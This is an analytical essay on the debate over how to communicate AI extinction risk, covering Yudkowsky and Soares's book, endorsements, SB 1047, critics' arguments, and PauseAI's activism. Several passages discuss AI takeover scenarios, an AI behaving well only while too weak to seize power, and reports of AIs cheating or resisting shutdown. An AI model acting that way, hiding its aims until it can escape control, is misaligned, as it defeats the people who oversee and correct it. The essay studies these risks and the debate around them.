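A former PauseAI organiser commented that a year there had brought them closer to Soares's view. They had expected to recruit people through other complaints about AI and bring them round to extinction later, as some people go vegan for the environment and then come to care about animals. PauseAI persuaded the organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but the material got no response. Campaigns based on copyright also drew little attention. The organiser now thought extinction should be at the centre of everything PauseAI did.

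This is useful evidence because it comes from someone who had tried the alternative. However, the failure of one indirect approach doesn't show that the direct one succeeds.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with Soares that speakers should not seem ashamed. But he thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience had never considered it, because listeners might wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares accepted this and said he did not want anyone to feign certainty. He wanted speakers to convey that companies were trying to build superintelligence with very little idea of what they were doing, which a person can say with confidence whether they put the risk at 25 percent or 90 percent.

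The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wanted to go much further. He argued that people who believed the warnings should call AI developers evil and ostracise them, because otherwise nobody would think the warnings sincere. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and was one of the people this was supposed to shame, said it only made him less willing to talk to those who did it. Soares, who was moderating the discussion, allowed general debate about whether avoiding the word "evil" was cowardly but discouraged arguments about whether AI company staff deserved it.

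Miller's test of sincerity resembles the one Mike Solana applied to Yudkowsky in 2023 and has the same flaw, although neither Miller nor Soares made the comparison.

### The endorsements as evidence

Soares's main evidence was the praise he and Yudkowsky collected for the book before publication. As he remembered it, they approached only seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and the seventh said they had no time.

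He acknowledged that the rest of his evidence was selective. He and Yudkowsky had sent unsolicited emails to celebrities such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few answered. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, although some praised the book in private. The two men did much better with people they could reach through a distant acquaintance, including Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. They tried to keep a table of every attempt, but it "devolved into chaos", so the overall success rate is unknown.

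The security professionals are the best part of this evidence because Soares could say how many he had asked. But there were only seven, and even in a random sample, five out of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 29 and 96 percent. This sample was not random, since the two men chose whom to approach.

People can also praise a book without agreeing with it. The supplement prints statements from six former security officials and advisers, apparently the only ones who answered.

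| Endorser | Former role | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal | Special assistant to the president for national security | The case for near-certain annihilation is "compelling"; governments must act together |
| Fiona Hill | National Security Council | The book is serious, and a plea to step back from self-annihilation |
| R.P. Eddy | National Security Council | The book is a warning; readers should demand "guardrails" |
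| Suzanne Spaulding | Department of Homeland Security | The issue is serious and demands attention |
| Emma Sky | Adviser to the US commander in Iraq | The warning is urgent and essential reading |
| Jack Shanahan | Head of the Pentagon's AI centre | He doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but favours prudent steps |

Only Wolfsthal comes close to endorsing the thesis, and none of the six explicitly calls for a worldwide ban. The statements do support the more modest conclusion that respected people in Washington would put their names to a book with this title. That surprised a friend of Soares's who favoured caution and said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window.

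Soares conceded that no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. Their silence fits his theory that people are more worried than they admit, but it fits equally well if they praised the book only to be polite.

### How two people read the same veto

The cautious friend had helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. During the drafting, Soares advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to propose rules with real force. They did not take this advice, and legislators then weakened the bill further.

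The friend thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares thought the mildness was the problem. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said that regulation would put the United States behind China, and to J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares concluded from such remarks that politicians saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry and had not understood that the supporters of regulation feared extinction.

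He admitted that the veto could not settle the matter, since each of them could explain it. He also described the bill as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports. That understates the bill, which would also have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. A legislator who read it therefore had some sign that its authors were worried about more than reporting.

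In the comments, Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger. AI companies and investors had lobbied against the actual bill. Soares replied that he recalled expecting his version to be less likely to pass, though he warned that this might be hindsight. He thought his version would have done more for the public conversation. He also thought the actual bill had given the impression that nobody could mention extinction and be taken seriously, and that safety reports would deal with the problem.

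The friend wanted a law and judged the advice by whether it would help pass one, but in his answer Soares put politicians' understanding of the danger first, even if that meant losing a bill. Shlegeris thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it was far from enough, and on that view its defeat was a real loss.

#### Whether 2025 tells us about 2023

In a footnote, Soares reported the friend's further reservation that although the endorsements showed courage working in 2025, this "does not necessarily imply it would have worked in 2023".

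Another commenter agreed. They had written most of a report in 2023 and met resistance behind the scenes to printing even the words "extinction" and "AGI". By 2025 whole government offices took AGI seriously, where once at most one person had. The commenter gave most of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Shlegeris thought the change in Washington came almost entirely from AI becoming more capable.

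Soares answered that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023. He agreed that AI progress had some effect, and that the conversation changed markedly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model in early 2025. But he thought that reports of AIs cheating or resisting shutdown had mattered at least as much, and that officials had heard about them from people willing to be blunt.

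Soares did not use the TIME essay in his argument, although it was the obvious test case from 2023 and had all the courage he could ask for. Its record was mixed, from the question at the White House to the reported scorn inside one leading lab, so it would not have clearly supported his case. Nobody knows how a gentler essay by Yudkowsky would have done. The friend's reservation therefore stands, and it also applies to the future, because an approach that worked in the mood of 2025 may fail when the mood changes.

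One of Soares's judgments has held up fairly well. In January 2025 Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast, somewhat dismissively, about killer robots annihilating humanity. Friends of Soares took this as a bad sign, but he took it as a good one because Cruz had at least begun to think about the danger. Cruz's "scary as hell" remark in September 2026 fits this reading, but it followed Jacob Coxon's warning, so it is hard to know what changed Cruz's mind.

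### Arnold's defence of the title

The book's title annoyed many people who shared its authors' general concern. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong and writes there as Raemon, answered them in *The title is reasonable* (2025). He separated complaints that critics tended to treat as one.

Some accused Yudkowsky and Soares of exaggerating. Arnold thought this was plainly false, because years of consistent writing showed that both men believed the title. Others accused them of overconfidence that would discredit the whole field. Arnold was less confident than they were, but he saw no obvious error in their reasoning, and thought people deserved public blame only for errors that should have been obvious. He did fault them for leaving out one reason for their confidence, which was that MIRI had spent years trying to design an AI that would let people correct it, and had brought in mathematicians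 to help, without finding a good idea.

He had most sympathy for the complaint that sensational views crowd out careful ones, but he thought a bias towards reassurance did more harm. He could think of about five people concerned with AI risk who might have done real damage by being sensational, and a couple of hundred who had done damage by not wanting to sound weird.

Arnold put the chance that the title was true at about 60 percent, and the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at about 80 percent. He could call the title reasonable despite a roughly 40 percent chance that it was false because he was judging whether its authors had behaved well, and honest people can be wrong. But a reader in a bookshop wants to know whether the title is true, and his defence supports that much less strongly than it seems to.

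He also said the two men would not tone it down because they had already done so for about eight years, deferring to people who told them they were bad at public relations. In their view, the result was that OpenAI co-opted the effective altruism movement and started a race. Arnold did not mention the TIME essay, so it is only an inference that Yudkowsky was breaking with the same eight years of restraint when he wrote it.

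Arnold also expected the book to help moderates, as Malcolm X is sometimes said to have helped Martin Luther King. Someone who wanted less than a total shutdown could point to Yudkowsky and propose something milder. The experiments on radical flanks give little support to this expectation, because publishing a book is not a more radical tactic than publishing a magazine essay.

#### Soares's replies

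Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, objected to the words "everyone dies". He argued that an AI that had taken over could keep humans alive using perhaps a billionth of its resources, like a tenth of a cent to somebody with a million dollars, so even very slight kindness might be enough. Soares replied that the amount didn't matter, because the AI would still need some reason to use it on humans, and nobody knew how to give it one.

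Greenblatt also thought an AI might spare people to trade with distant aliens who cared about them. Soares wished that those who relied on this idea would say plainly that AI would probably destroy almost everything but might sell copies of us to aliens. He was happy to call that outcome death when speaking to a general audience, and would do the same if an AI kept creatures that resembled humans as dogs resemble wolves.

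This settles less than Soares suggested. Greenblatt agreed that copying people without their consent could count as killing them. But he also expected some humans to survive in the ordinary sense in most AI takeovers, and those people would not be dead under any definition. He put the chance that a takeover would kill everyone at around 30 percent. He still thought a takeover would probably kill most people and would destroy most of what the future could hold, so the dispute matters more for the title than for deciding whether to prevent a takeover.

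Soares was surprised and saddened that people who thought the situation reckless kept quiet because they disagreed with parts of the book. He thought they could say that the world ought to stop and then explain why they had more hope than he did.

### What the two men repeated and what they changed

| | Essay, March 2023 | Book, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky and Soares |
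| Preparation | One day, at TIME's request | Begun in early 2024, on Soares's initiative |
| Argument | A few pages, with the main premise barely defended | A short book and a much longer online supplement |
| Means of persuasion | An email about a child's lost tooth | Parables and a story about an AI called Sable |
| Endorsers | None | Former security officials, Bernanke and others |
| Timing | Two weeks after GPT-4, on the day of the pause letter | A planned launch with advance orders and a media tour |
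| Central demand | An indefinite worldwide ban | A worldwide halt until people know how to proceed safely |

The book left the essay's central claim and demand almost unchanged and mainly added the argument that readers of the essay had found missing. Arnold, who complains that Yudkowsky often argues as if he were "talking to idiots", did not find that tone in the book. He liked that it gave several independent reasons for a conclusion, so that a reader who rejected some still had to deal with the rest.

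The endorsements addressed a different weakness. In 2023 Yudkowsky had asked TIME's readers to trust him, though most had never heard of him. Two and a half years later, a former Federal Reserve chairman recommended the book. MIRI's wish for a public face other than Yudkowsky was partly fulfilled, since he now shared the work with Soares. Nobody at MIRI seems to have said that the essay's reception prompted these changes, so these lessons too are inferred.

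The book repeats one fault of the 2023 essay, which clarified its claims in addenda that many readers never saw. In the book's supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky explain that their title does not express complete certainty. They mean it as someone would who saw a friend raise a vial of poison and shouted, "Don't drink that! You'll die!" The explanation is sensible, but many buyers of the book will never see it. Albergotti, who read the book and interviewed both men, still found its conclusion "absolute".

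### The argument in 2026

By 2026 the case for bluntness had become a criticism of particular organisations. Rob Bensinger, who had defended the essay in 2023 and still worked on communications at MIRI, criticised what he called a culture of "caginess" and "soft-pedaling" around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. When others objected that Anthropic's leaders had often spoken of the danger, Bensinger replied that anyone could collect a few frightening quotations, and that the company should be judged by its average statement, weighted by how prominently it displayed each one.

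Bensinger's main example was Dario Amodei's estimate, given when asked in an onstage interview, of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Bensinger thought that nobody outside the field would understand the phrase to include the deaths of most people, and he noted that Anthropic's home page carried no such warning. He also quoted Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant", which he considered indefensible given that Amodei expected extremely powerful AI within a few years.

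Bensinger said he was not asking Anthropic to adopt MIRI's views. A company could believe it had a good chance of solving alignment and still tell the public, prominently and plainly, that its product might kill them. An optimist can meet this standard, so it is harder to dismiss than the book's title. But he supported his argument with examples rather than a count of Anthropic's statements, and he apologised for making his original criticism of effective altruists sound broader than he intended.

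Bensinger's reply does not mention the TIME essay. His complaint closely matches the March 2023 LessWrong complaint that "the world was deceived", but the link between them is again an inference.

An earlier exchange between Bensinger and Shlegeris shows how easily hedged language can mislead. Bensinger took Will MacAskill's critical review of the book to mean that MacAskill thought the current course of AI was basically fine. This reading shocked Shlegeris, who pointed to a sentence in which MacAskill called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important". Bensinger thanked him for the correction. Shlegeris thought MIRI's staff often made this mistake, hearing "probably fine" as "guaranteed to be fine". He may be right, but a member of the public is even more likely than a professional in the field to miss a warning in the middle of a critical review.

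## The 2025 case against confident doom messaging and its use of the 2023 experience

Many people who took the risk of an AI takeover seriously, including Will MacAskill, still disliked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some thought Yudkowsky and Soares were more certain of extinction than the evidence justified. Some complained that the two men treated a disputed belief as obvious, which could put off people new to it. Others opposed any popular movement against AI, however its leaders worded their warnings.

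These complaints are separate, though people often combine them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) favours talking about concrete harms instead of catastrophe to mobilise the public. It predicts that American policy will otherwise keep favouring the tech industry.

### More certainty than the evidence allows

In *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier argued that the book's certainty depends on a "fast takeoff", an abrupt jump from subhuman to superhuman ability at most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend this idea. They write that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thought this was true only if today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach researchers anything useful. She expected more than one shot if AI improves continuously.

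Collier also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky's conclusion never changed. In 2006 he assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he expected its values to warp as it rapidly improved itself. The book says that AIs will have alien values because engineers grow AIs without understanding them. Collier had reason to ask what evidence would have changed his conclusion, though a conclusion can still be right after the first argument for it has been dropped.

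Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, replied that the book's argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. The AI in its fictional scenario cannot improve itself much, and becomes vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control. He compared the problem to stopping an asteroid detected late. Engineers have spacecraft and relevant experience, but they get only one real attempt, because a miss kills everyone. Rob Bensinger gave a similar example in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day could still face a coup, and the general's good behaviour while he is too weak to win is little evidence of what he will do later.

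Harms is right that gradual progress does not provide a second attempt at the lethal stage, but having only one attempt doesn't make failure nearly certain. To reach that conclusion, he also needs his claim that research on weaker systems is relevant but insufficient. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident of this when researchers might have extra time and help from AIs of roughly human ability. Harms's reply therefore does not refute the overconfidence objection, which Paul Christiano made in much the same form in 2022.

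Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that Collier stood by her view. He also quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who disagreed with much of her review but thought she was close to a better criticism, which was that Yudkowsky had expected AI to pass very quickly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, and it had not. There might therefore be a period when people can use AIs that are not yet strongly superhuman for alignment research. Mowshowitz called this a major source of hope, though he expected the period to last years rather than decades.

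In mathematics, the period for learning from weaker systems already looks short. Bensinger wrote that the leap made by the book's fictional AI was no larger than ones the field regularly makes, and guessed that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would be a future test of the same kind. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026. This weakens the hope for a long learning period, but we still don't know whether a short one would be enough.

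#### How much certainty the argument needs

In a comment on Raymond Arnold's *The title is reasonable*, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to put the chance of extinction on the current path above 98 percent. He thought a figure above 20 percent was "highly defensible" and supported many of the same conclusions. In his view, claiming more than they needed to gave thoughtful readers an easy reason to reject the rest of their argument.

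Arnold answered that critics should say which step they rejected instead of reacting to how confident the authors sounded. Nanda replied that his real objection was not to any single step. He thought many of the arguments could be true or false, and he did not see how they could justify putting the chance of survival below 2 percent.

Some invented numbers show why. If humanity had four independent ways to survive, each with a 5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. For the total to be below 2 percent, each would need a chance of about half a percent or less. The calculation changes if the four are not independent, because one deep difficulty with alignment could make them all fail.

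The same arithmetic can also favour the AI. Gary Marcus complained in his review that the book's scenario is very improbable because it strings together unlikely events. Mowshowitz answered that the AI would try many plans at once, keep others in reserve, and need only one to succeed. So a confident estimate in either direction requires a reason to think one side's options will all fail together.

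Nanda's 20 percent is certainly enough to justify strict safety rules, but it may not justify a moratorium enforced by airstrikes. At that level of risk, such a moratorium might be worth the added danger of nuclear war only if it were fairly likely to work. The higher figure that Yudkowsky and Soares give is therefore of some use to their case, because they are asking for much more than most of their critics are.

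#### Two versions of the title

In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with techniques like today's. But he thought Yudkowsky and Soares kept switching between this and the simpler claim that everyone would die if anyone built it at all. He argued that by the time superintelligence arrives, researchers may have spent years working with powerful AIs and watching them fail in harmful ways. Yudkowsky and Soares believe such differences from today will not change the outcome, but Shlegeris thought they said almost nothing to defend that belief.

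His colleague Ryan Greenblatt called this a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Greenblatt expected AIs short of superintelligence to do an enormous amount of alignment research first. His example was a million AIs, each somewhat smarter than a human and each working for 100 years.

Oliver Habryka, who works on LessWrong with Arnold, doubted that anyone could get so much work out of AIs without substantially slowing down. Greenblatt considered a smaller case, with more than 100,000 AIs and 20 years of work. Habryka pointed out that this was 50 times less labour. Greenblatt said the lower figure was perhaps his best guess at how much work would remove most of the risk, and admitted he had not properly analysed whether alignment could keep up with capabilities. After working through some examples, he expected to raise his estimate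 of the danger.

This exchange was more productive than most of the argument about tone because it turned a dispute over confidence into a question about how much research AIs could do in a given time, and one participant changed position. It also suggests that the critics' lower estimates were not always better supported than the authors' high ones.

### What the critics wanted instead

Critics who agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident disagreed about whether the book would do harm.

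| Critic | View of the danger | Verdict on the book | Use of the TIME essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collier | AI could plausibly take over the world | Read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead | None |
| MacAskill | 1–10% risk of a takeover | Disappointing; unsure whether the message does net good | Guesses that it put off a large funder |
| Nanda | More than 20% is defensible | Probably does net good | None |
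| Shlegeris | Unclear whether humanity will survive | Recommends it to the general public, apart from the last part | None |

Shlegeris's view is especially useful because he disliked so much about the two men's approach. He didn't love them as the public face of AI safety and thought they would give officials poor advice. He still called the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and found it a "shocking oversight" that nobody had written one earlier. People who fear that bad messengers will crowd out better ones have to explain why nobody better had already made the case.

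The Argument's review set aside questions about the authors and the cultural moment. It argued that when a book claims technology companies are about to kill everyone, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. That is the right priority for a reviewer, but a funder or campaigner also has to ask how people will respond.

#### MacAskill and the missing funder

MacAskill offered the most direct evidence of the 2023 essay's effect. In 2024 he had tried to persuade a potential funder to support AI safety. The person took the risk of AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. MacAskill called the conversation "a total misfire". The potential funder equated AI safety with stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear what they considered a bad idea. MacAskill wrote, "My guess was that EY's TIME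 article was a big factor there."

If MacAskill's guess is right, this may be the largest identifiable harm the essay did. Opinion polls would not detect it, since one rich donor can matter more to a small field than thousands of sympathetic readers. But MacAskill does not report that the person mentioned the essay. By 2024 the pause letter and the protest group PauseAI had also linked AI safety with stopping development, so the misunderstanding could have come from them.

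The anecdote is also weak evidence for the charge of overconfidence, because the potential funder already accepted the danger and objected to the demand. The anecdote better supports jacquesthibs's fear that a hopeless demand would damage the safety community's credibility.

A commenter replied that nobody who called stopping AI a dumb idea could really take the danger seriously. This is unfair, because a person can think a disaster is likely and still think one proposed remedy is hopeless. Bensinger answered such pessimism better by arguing that people who refuse to support a proposal because they think it won't happen make it less likely to happen.

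MacAskill instead favoured an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. He thought many technical and political measures would each help a little, and he feared that the book would draw people away from the easier ones. Some might centralise AI development to control it, which would make it easier for a few humans to seize power. Others might decide that a ban was impossible and give up, as he thought some people had done about climate change because of gloomy messages. He added that the risk of people giving up did not justify misleading anyone about one's views.

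Mowshowitz did not endorse the book's full demand, but thought Yudkowsky and Soares should still make it if they believed nothing less would work. The disagreement with MacAskill is therefore partly factual. The value of protecting easier wins depends on how much they reduce the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they barely change it.

#### Support for slowing down, with conditions

Drake Thomas, another commenter on Arnold's post, answered Soares's complaint that worried critics of the book seldom added that everyone ought to stop. Thomas said he argued for whichever point his audience was missing. On LessWrong he took alarm about AI for granted and argued that survival was possible, but he told people who just found AI exciting that it was insanely dangerous. He agreed that critics writing for the general public should make both points.

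MacAskill had posted his review on Twitter, where more than 100,000 people saw it, and he later had some sympathy for the complaint that it lacked a sense of alarm. He said the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. But his disagreement with the book went beyond its tone. In the same reply he leaned towards thinking that faster progress at that moment was mildly good, partly because society would wake up sooner. He wanted to slow the later period, when AIs would be rapidly improving other AIs.

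Shlegeris comes closer to objecting only to the message. He would have backed a book arguing that developers must show an extremely low probability of extinction and were not on track to do so. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent drew attention in September 2026. That fits Nanda's view that a warning doesn't need near-certainty to alarm people, although Hubinger's position inside a leading AI company must have helped.

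### Treating a disputed belief as obvious

Zack Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, distinguished between confidence based on evidence and confidence based on delivery. Mowshowitz thought Robinson's criticism of the book was poor, but the distinction is good. How likely someone thinks doom is doesn't determine whether they patiently explain their reasons to a newcomer or sneer at anyone who asks for an argument.

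Collier found an example in the chapter on why an AI would kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with strange goals would be as unlikely to create a flourishing human future as people are to make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones. They say they could end the chapter there. Collier thought they "visibly resent being called on to defend" the point, though she acknowledged that they answered several objections. Mowshowitz replied that the point really was obvious and that he would "die on this hill". He may be right, but the book was for readers who don't already find it obvious, and they need the explanation.

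Shlegeris had raised the same problem with Soares in June 2025, and Soares had agreed that speakers should not feign certainty, so they disagreed little in principle. Neither man needed the essay to make his point, although its shift from calling an outcome likely to calling it certain would have illustrated the problem well.

#### Rewriting the essay for officials

LessWrong users discussed the essay again in March 2025, when *Superintelligence Strategy* came out and made some of the mockery of Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence look hasty. One commenter explained why Yudkowsky might still have been better received if he had written for people in national security.

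The commenter thought such readers would have wanted to know how governments could reach an agreement, track the chips, keep the ban effective as training became cheaper, and detect cheating, and what benefits of AI the world would give up. Yudkowsky had not explained how to carry out his ban and had given a neutral official little sign that he understood how large a task it was. The commenter added that few officials have the time or inclination to assess an argument from first principles, so they look for concrete evidence or expert opinion.

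If the commenter had shared Yudkowsky's beliefs, they would have concentrated on tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour in AIs. The results might persuade technical experts, whose agreement could then move policy. Yudkowsky had less reason to choose this route, because he doubted there was time for it. In November 2025, his colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that answered many of the practical questions. Events in 2026 gave the commenter's approach some support, since OpenAI paused training after an alarming incident and Congress took notice when senior researchers spoke up.

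The commenter still thought it was fine that Yudkowsky had written the essay. In 2023 they and others had worried that it would make "safety as a whole" look bad. Two years later, so many people were warning about AI that each could say they disagreed with the others. The commenter now thought people should have welcomed this variety earlier, and that treating reputation as shared property had led them to expect a veto over what others said. This is one of the few cases in which someone drew a clear lesson from the 2023 dispute and changed their mind. The commenter's position supports criticising the essay's wording without saying Yudkowsky should have kept quiet.

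#### Whether extinction should come first

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on opinion polls rather than the essay. In Britain, 89 percent of people wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, and 84 percent worried that the government cared more about the technology industry than about public safety. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI capabilities more slowly.

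These figures show that campaigners can find wide support for regulation without opening with extinction. The polls did not compare the two approaches, so they don't show that opening with extinction loses support, and neither Hoes and Gilardi's experiments nor the former PauseAI organiser's experience suggests that it does. The best opening probably depends on the demand. Campaigners for a regulator can start with public distrust of technology companies, but those who want to ban superintelligence must at some point explain what it might do.

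### The case against a popular movement

Two weeks before the book came out, Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a mass movement would probably do more harm than good. He thought the arguments about losing control of AI were too complicated to keep such a movement united. Organisers would have to recruit people who were angry about lost jobs, the environment or big technology companies, and those concerns could come to dominate the movement, especially as a populist presidential election approached in 2028.

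He also thought a popular movement could not keep up with changes in safety policy. A movement founded to demand a pause at GPT-4's level of ability would have been demanding something unworkable by 2025. The 2023 pause letter called for essentially that pause, though Leicht did not name the letter. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united very different people behind one demand, and Leicht doubted anyone could have moved them on to another.

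Leicht's most original argument was that safety funders could undermine popular opposition to AI by organising it. In 2025, 99 US senators voted down a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Leicht attributed the defeat to popular opposition, voiced by the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which politicians believed was genuine. If safety funders had organised that opposition, he argued, the proposal's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured, and might then have dismissed public concern about AI in general.

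Leicht also worried about the effect on experts. He thought the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had funded effective altruism, had already hurt AI safety, and that a badly behaved protest would get more coverage than careful policy work. He acknowledged that radicals can help moderates if the public sees them as separate, but thought this would be hard when the same donors funded both. He preferred narrow groups with their own members, such as Encode, which represents young people and has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

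Leicht came closest to addressing Yudkowsky's essay when he remarked that safety arguments had not failed as a political platform for "a lack of Time magazine covers". He drew his evidence from Brexit, Bankman-Fried and the Senate vote. The Senate vote also counts partly against him, because ordinary voters' opinions defeated a proposal the industry wanted. He accepted public pressure but objected to manufacturing it. But most movements have paid organisers, and it is often hard to distinguish organising people's concern from manufacturing it.

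#### Replies from the organisers

One reader who had come to AI safety from outside the field was furious with Leicht and asked how he dared suggest that ordinary people should not rally their friends and neighbours. Leicht had not denied ordinary people a right to an opinion, but the reader had a point, because it is awkward for a small group of experts to decide that the public is too unreliable to help.

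PauseAI's leaders gave a more practical answer in 2026. They argued that policy experts can persuade a politician who still won't act because she has no political reason to. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, had agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They conceded that a movement needs one clear demand rather than a shifting list of policies, and theirs is an international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI. That demand will stay relevant longer than a limit fixed at GPT-4, although a treaty would still need technical limits that are kept up to date.

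To prevent capture, PauseAI requires its local chapters to follow a common charter and can withdraw their right to use its name. It also avoids party politics and refuses to work with groups it expects to encourage violence. These rules give it some control over its chapters, but not over other people who dislike AI. According to Transformer, an NBC News poll found that American voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Another organiser could easily use that anger for a different purpose.

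Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion between Hollywood writers striking over AI, communities fighting data centers and researchers worried about superintelligence. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a 2026 forum post, proposes building a coalition anyway. It warns safety advocates against correcting people's complaints about data centers, because the corrections sound condescending and the lost goodwill outweighs their benefit. This is close to what Leicht feared, since a movement that stops correcting its allies can end up campaigning on their mistaken claims.

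So far there has been little of a movement for anyone to capture. The same post reports that the march on Washington promoted with the book had attracted only a little over 1,000 pledges. PauseAI's leaders described a London protest of 300 people as the largest AI safety protest to date, and put their total resources since 2023 at about $600,000. Leicht's prediction about what happens to a large movement is therefore still untested, and so is PauseAI's belief that its rules would hold one together.

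Maxime Fournes, one of PauseAI's leaders, acknowledged that people like Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from the group to protect a middle-ground position. This confirms that respected moderates see a drawback in being associated with campaigners. It also shows that they can separate themselves from campaigners, as Leicht said they would need to.

#### The danger of taking sides

Leicht later turned against the central demand as well. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, which disputes his reasoning, summarises his view that AI development is going fairly well and that a pause will appeal only to the radical wings of both American parties. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 fits this prediction, since both are on the left. Senator Ted Cruz expressed alarm that month, which shows that fear of AI extends beyond the left, but he did not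 call for a pause.

The partisan gap in YouGov's polling is a problem for campaigners, but it opened while the protest movement was still tiny, so a mass movement cannot have been the main cause. Staying out of popular politics would not have kept the subject neutral.

### Whether activism makes enemies

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post about hostility between groups of any size, argues that activists attract attention with dramatic stories of enemies, and that people who expect others to destroy them are more likely to attack first. The author objects to enmity rather than conflict itself, because opponents can still look for a settlement, while enemies generally stop looking for one. The author thinks extinction becomes more likely if governments and AI companies come to see each other as enemies.

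In the public example, Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, that AI company leaders would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The author disagreed with the message and was struck by how few people asked whether it was wise. One commenter who reread it thought Yudkowsky was warning the world's political leaders in general that AI executives threatened their power.

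Protesters have been hostile too. A critic quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* described a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI and Anthropic "suck" and that Demis Hassabis was reckless. The critic found this juvenile and unlikely to build the relationships that safety work needs. The critic also accused PauseAI supporters of calling executives evil, but conceded that the source provided did not show it.

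The post on enmity does not use the TIME essay. Its request is much like Andrew Critch's in May 2023, when he asked colleagues to stop vilifying OpenAI. Its author is concerned with what leaders might do to each other rather than with attacks by individuals, such as the one on Sam Altman's home.

Commenters raised two serious difficulties. If one group is already endangering another, the threatened group may need to recognise the danger, and refusing to name it helps only the group causing it. People who weigh every statement by its effect on relations may also stop telling the truth. One commenter cited the apparent hostility between Altman and Dario Amodei, which matters to anyone planning an agreement that requires their companies to cooperate.

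Another commenter compared AI developers to a mad scientist experimenting on people without their consent, and called them enemies if they would not stop. Someone replied that critics could condemn what developers do without calling them evil people, because a person who accepts that description may feel free to behave worse. Another offered to talk to anyone working on AI capabilities and explain, kindly and openly, why they should stop.
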